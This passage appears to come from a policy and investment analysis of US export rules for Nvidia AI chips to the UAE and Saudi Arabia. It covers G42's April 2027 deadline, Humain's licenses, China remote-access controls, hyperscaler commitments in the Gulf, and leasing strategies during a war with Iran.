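On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into group A:5. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only member of the group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, through which countries coordinate their restrictions. BIS cited, among other reasons, the UAE's "key role advancing U.S. interests" in the war with Iran. The war therefore helped the UAE get chips, although it also made it more dangerous to keep them there.

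Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the rule widens the exceptions to the licensing system but doesn't remove it. BIS still requires a license for advanced chips unless the final recipient and all the users are on an approved list. Many news reports nonetheless described the chips as license-free for the UAE.

| Who receives the chips in the UAE | License needed? | End date |
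|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | None |
| MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | — |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | — |

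The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved company can buy. Of the six partners in Stargate UAE, only G42, OpenAI and Oracle are on the list. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are not, which matters only if they want to own or use the chips there themselves. Khazna isn't listed by name either, but a developer can provide the building without owning the servers.

The American companies' approval has no end date, so OpenAI or Oracle could keep bringing chips to Abu Dhabi even if G42's approval lapses in April. The deadline therefore matters much more for G42 than for the campus, unless the partners are relying on G42 to buy the chips.

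### Why G42 might sell a majority

G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. The rule doesn't define a US company, which could mean one headquartered in the United States, majority-owned by Americans, or both. Under the legal text, the approval also expires automatically unless BIS gives notice, so G42 would be wise to get written confirmation even if it reorganizes in time.

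The Wall Street Journal reported in July that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September the talks were about a majority stake, with a new company in the United States as the other option, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg. No deal appears to have been announced by 7 December.

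That leaves 120 days, which is very little time to sell most of a large state-linked company. Buyers would have to price assets within range of Iranian missiles, and Abu Dhabi would have to give up control of its main AI company. A US company that holds only the chips and the cloud business would be easier to arrange, if Washington accepts it.

G42 can also apply to stay on the list without changing its ownership. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, and BIS has another five to inform the company, so G42 would need to apply by 2 March to get an answer before the deadline. BIS would have discretion to approve the application, and the administration that wrote the rule is friendly to the UAE. An extension or a new US company therefore seems more likely by April than a completed majority sale.

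If G42 does nothing, it will need a license for new chips. Khazna can still rent data center halls to American companies, but G42 would find it harder to expand its own cloud business or export AI services.

### How Humain gets its chips

Humain needs US export licenses for its chips because Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4 and not in A:5. The requirement depends on where the chips are going, so an American company that brings chips to Riyadh needs a license too. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restored the license requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

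Washington approved 35,000 chips for Humain in November 2025. That month, the company announced plans to get up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years for sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to EconoTimes. The approved chips are about 6% of that maximum. Chips for the American sites don't need an export license, but Humain would need approval for many more chips if it put even a quarter of the 600,000 in Saudi Arabia.

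Mohammed Soliman, who also works for the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. But its largest new owner since then is Aramco, which the Saudi state controls. Aramco's money helps pay for the chips but doesn't add American ownership.

A licensing system also lets Washington slow Humain down without announcing a change of policy, because officials can take longer to process an application. An investor in Humain should ask how many chips its existing licenses cover, how many have arrived, and whether the licenses allow it to rent the chips to foreign customers.

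### The worry about China, and the replies

The main objection to sending advanced chips to the Gulf is that China may benefit from them. Smugglers could take the chips out of the region, or a Gulf cloud company could rent them to a Chinese customer over the internet. Critics feared that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026).

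Smuggling chips out of a large campus would be fairly hard to hide. A rack of 72 chips weighs more than a ton, and an inspector can count the racks. Renting is harder to detect because the chips never move and the customer may use a company registered elsewhere.

The UAE's defenders point to its own controls. BIS describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and keeps an export control officer there. Before its first approval, G42 argued that it had the protocols to own and house the most advanced chips safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that A:5 status will strengthen AI security and calls some of the commentary "inaccurate", according to Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). G42 and Core42 benefit from the decision, so outside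 inspections would be better evidence than their assurances.

Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules on renting computing power in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule applies wherever the data center is. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

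This control also applies to G42, because under the July rule companies on the approved list must still follow BIS's restrictions on how the chips are used and who uses them, including the November control. BIS can also downgrade a country that tolerates evasion, so the UAE could lose its A:5 status if it ignored hidden Chinese customers. The critics' concern about renting is therefore weaker than it was in July, although enforcement still depends on data centers knowing who their customers really are.

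The other objection concerns President Trump's business interests. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

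This makes the policy easier to attack, though none of it shows that chips have reached China. BIS changed the UAE's status without a vote in Congress and could change it again the same way. A campus meant to operate for 15 years or more will need chips under several administrations.

### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI is the most important customer in Abu Dhabi because G42 is building the first gigawatt of capacity for it. There appears to be no public lease that specifies a number of megawatts and an obligation to pay for them.

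OpenAI doesn't need a war to change its mind about a Stargate site abroad. It paused its British project over electricity prices, for example.

The company has stopped using the Stargate name for newer projects, according to Fattah and colleagues, and the first phase in Abu Dhabi has reportedly dropped it too. Dropping the name doesn't by itself change the contract, but it would make it easier for the owners to offer the halls to other tenants, and less noticeable if OpenAI took less space.

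In September, OpenAI claimed "good progress" on both infrastructure and adoption. "Adoption" could mean government offices using ChatGPT, which OpenAI can provide from servers in another country. The statement does not show whether OpenAI is using all of the first gigawatt or only a small part of it.

The same evidence can also be read more favorably, since OpenAI kept the UAE project while cutting others, even though Iran had threatened the site by name. Gulf investors' money and G42's role as builder may be two of the reasons. The first real test will come when the 200 MW opens and OpenAI can confirm how much of it is running its models.

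Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) reported that other American companies were discussing tenancies at the campus in September 2025, before the war. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were in talks, with Google and Microsoft the furthest along, but none had signed. The lack of signed tenants therefore can't be entirely due to the war.

### Microsoft and Amazon

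Microsoft plans to spend more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030. Its president, Brad Smith, described this as continuing to build infrastructure and expand operations in the region, according to Reuters' *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (2026). The figure includes operating costs as well as capital spending, as TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) makes clear. Even if all of it went into new AI data centers, it would buy only about a third of a gigawatt:

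$10 billion ÷ $30 billion per GW ≈ 0.33 GW

Much of the money may not be new, since Microsoft had already said in November 2025 that it would spend $7.9 billion in the UAE alone between 2026 and 2029. That month, it also announced 200 MW of additional capacity with G42, separate from the 200 MW for Stargate UAE, built by Khazna and due to start opening before the end of 2026. The Microsoft and G42 project is one of the larger customer commitments in the Gulf, but Microsoft doesn't appear to have said since the war began whether the 2026 date still holds.

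An earlier project with G42 shows that announced projects can fall through. The two companies announced a $1 billion data center project in Kenya in 2024. DW reports that it fell through in May 2026 but gives no reason.

Microsoft's Saudi cloud region did not open in November, as far as public records show. Microsoft's list of regions still marked it "coming soon" on 28 November, according to the software company ifynx's blog post *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), and no report of an opening had appeared by 7 December. ifynx cautions that Microsoft often updates its documents only on the day a region opens. If the region opens in December, it will miss the date Microsoft announced in August but meet the original target of the fourth quarter. A delay of a few weeks would be weak evidence that the war had held up the project.

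The location matters more for customers. Microsoft's region is in Dammam, on the Gulf coast, and has three availability zones but no partner region for backups. If an attack disabled all three zones, a bank legally required to keep its data in Saudi Arabia would have no other Microsoft region to use. Oracle already has regions in Jeddah and Riyadh, so its customers can more easily keep a distant backup within the country. Google has had a Saudi region since 2023, also in Dammam.

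Amazon is offering up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028 while advising against using its damaged regions. The two are consistent because Saudi Arabia is larger, so Amazon can choose a site farther from Iran. At Stargate UAE's price per megawatt, 50 MW with chips would cost about $1.5 billion.

Amazon has a bigger Saudi project that should open sooner. It announced an ordinary cloud region there in March 2024, with a planned investment of more than $5.3 billion, and said in August 2026 that the region was on track to open in December. An opening this month would show more clearly than the 50 MW offer that Amazon is willing to start new operations in the Gulf states during the war.

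### Humain's deal with Nvidia

Humain announced its 84 MW expansion with Nvidia in October without giving a contract value, customer names or financing terms. EconoTimes passes on more detail from The National:

| Part of the deal | Capacity | Chips | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra systems | 14 MW | About 6,000 | Installation starts in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Vera Rubin systems for an unnamed US customer | 50 MW | About 15,000 | June 2027 |
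| Vera Rubin systems for Humain's own cloud | 20 MW | About 6,000 | July or August 2027 |

The National reported a total of 21,000 chips for the two Vera Rubin projects, and the table divides them in proportion to each project's power. Both projects depend on final agreements, so only the first 14 MW looks close to certain.

The 50 MW for the US customer would be valuable because its chips are the newest in the deal, and June 2027 is soon enough that the customer must have plans for them. But the customer is unnamed, so it could withdraw without embarrassment. It could also be a company that has already announced a Saudi project, such as Amazon or xAI, in which case adding up the deals would count some capacity twice.

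Humain didn't say whether the 84 MW counts toward its earlier plans with Nvidia, which included up to 500 MW over five years. If it does, the new deal covers about a sixth of that total and may not be an expansion.

Nvidia's participation is weak evidence of demand, because Nvidia normally gets paid when it sells the chips, whether or not anyone uses them. The unnamed customer would have to pay for computing for years, so a signed contract from it would be stronger evidence than another announcement from Nvidia.

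Even on a generous count, Humain's known foreign customers would fill far less than its planned capacity. Amazon, Nebius and the unnamed company could each take up to 50 MW, and xAI has a framework agreement for 500 MW. The total is 650 MW, about a third of the 1.9 GW that Humain planned for 2030 and just over a fifth of its newer 3 GW target. Without xAI, the total is 150 MW.

### How much the Gulf could use itself

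Gulf governments can create some demand by running their own work in these data centers. But if Larry Ellison is right that the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi can serve every UAE government agency and business, the other 4 GW will need customers from abroad.

Ordinary chatbot use needs very little power. Suppose that all 11 million people in the UAE ask an AI model 20 questions a day, at 0.3 watt-hours per question, which is close to the averages that OpenAI and Google published in 2025:

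11 million × 20 × 0.3 watt-hours = 66 megawatt-hours a day

66 megawatt-hours ÷ 24 hours ≈ 3 MW

AI agents, which work on a task for minutes or hours, use far more power. If 3 million workers each had an agent running all the time and each agent used 100 watts, the country would need 300 MW. The 100-watt figure is a guess, and agents that write software or analyze video could use several times as much. Even heavy local use like this would fill only Khazna's first two buildings and part of the rest of the first gigawatt.

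Training could use much more computing capacity, but few companies in the Gulf train the largest models. Fatima Abu Salem, a computer scientist at the American University of Beirut, told DW that the region mostly depends on models from elsewhere. Researchers have also criticized the UAE's own models, Jais and K2 Think.

Data residency rules make some demand from local banks and government agencies dependable. ifynx, which builds software for Gulf clients, says one of the first questions in every Saudi project is now where the data will be stored. But these customers mostly need ordinary servers and storage, plus some AI. Each country's rules also apply separately, so Saudi banks' need to keep data in the kingdom doesn't create demand for data centers in Abu Dhabi.

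Most of the AI data center capacity planned in the UAE and Saudi Arabia would need foreign customers even if local demand tripled by 2030. The UAE's data centers drew an average of about 340 MW in 2025, based on Wood Mackenzie's estimate of their electricity use, and Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of capacity in early 2026. The AI campuses planned in each country are more than ten times as large.

Governments could order their agencies and state companies to rent more data center capacity. This would keep the sites busy and might help the developers borrow, but the rent would come from the same governments that paid for much of the construction. Investors judging how full a site is should count state and private customers separately.

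Replacing missing American tenants with Chinese companies would be hard. The November rule makes it very difficult to serve them with US chips, and serving them with Huawei's chips would break the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China.

### What a technology company can do

A company considering the Gulf has four main choices. The figures below assume a made-up rent of $2 million per megawatt a year, a 15-year lease, and chips at $20 million per megawatt.

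| Choice | Capacity taken now | Chips at risk | Rent owed over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to a large site | 200 MW | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| Lease in stages, with options on another 150 MW | 50 MW | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Keep only local services there | 10 MW | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Go elsewhere | None | None | None |

Committing to a Gulf site makes sense for a company that is short of power and believes the Gulf can deliver it sooner. If a 200 MW site earns a profit of $300 million a year and opens two years earlier in Abu Dhabi than anywhere else, the extra $600 million would offset a 15% chance of losing $4 billion of uninsured chips. This financial case no longer holds if the site opens no earlier. A large tenant can also ask G42 or Humain to own the chips, which would greatly reduce the tenant's potential loss.

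Leasing in stages costs more per megawatt because the landlord will want a fee for keeping space free, but it lets the company see how the war develops and whether the first servers run reliably before it leases more. American companies are in a strong position to ask for such terms in Abu Dhabi, where few others are allowed to use the campus. However, banks will lend less against a 50 MW lease than a 200 MW one, and the Gulf state will have to cover the difference.

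Most of the newer deals fit this pattern. The announced deals for Amazon, Nebius and an unnamed Humain customer are for about 50 MW each, and none has a publicly confirmed final contract.

A company that runs only local services in the Gulf can still sell to banks and governments that have to store data at home. It can train its models elsewhere and bring in only the finished versions. If it has backups in a second location, losing the site would be expensive for its customers but bearable for the company. Running only local services is a sensible minimum for Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which already have customers there, but it would leave the large campuses nearly empty.

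Building outside the Gulf is the safest option from Iran, but it may mean a longer wait for power. The November rule also added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the required reports are filed, so the hyperscalers that Abu Dhabi most wants can still build in Southeast Asia. A non-American company such as Nebius now faces more paperwork there, which makes Saudi Arabia slightly more attractive.

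Speakers told a forum in June that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf, according to *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026). They may well be right, because a company can stay in the region for years with 10 MW of local services, a much smaller commitment than filling 5 GW.

Leasing in stages looks like the best choice for most companies while the war lasts. It would probably leave Abu Dhabi and Humain with empty halls more often than empty servers, because a careful owner buys chips only after it has a customer. An unused hall costs about $10 million per megawatt, or $30 million with chips. Ma's empty servers would be a sign that G42 or Humain had bought chips in the hope of finding customers.

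Failure to attract customers might be hard to see at first, because American companies could keep their existing agreements and not use their options to take more space. Clearer signs would be a 50 MW deal that still has no named customer after June 2027, or a Khazna hall that has had power for six months without any company confirming that it runs workloads there. A surge of contracts with Emirati or Saudi state companies but no foreign ones would also be a warning.
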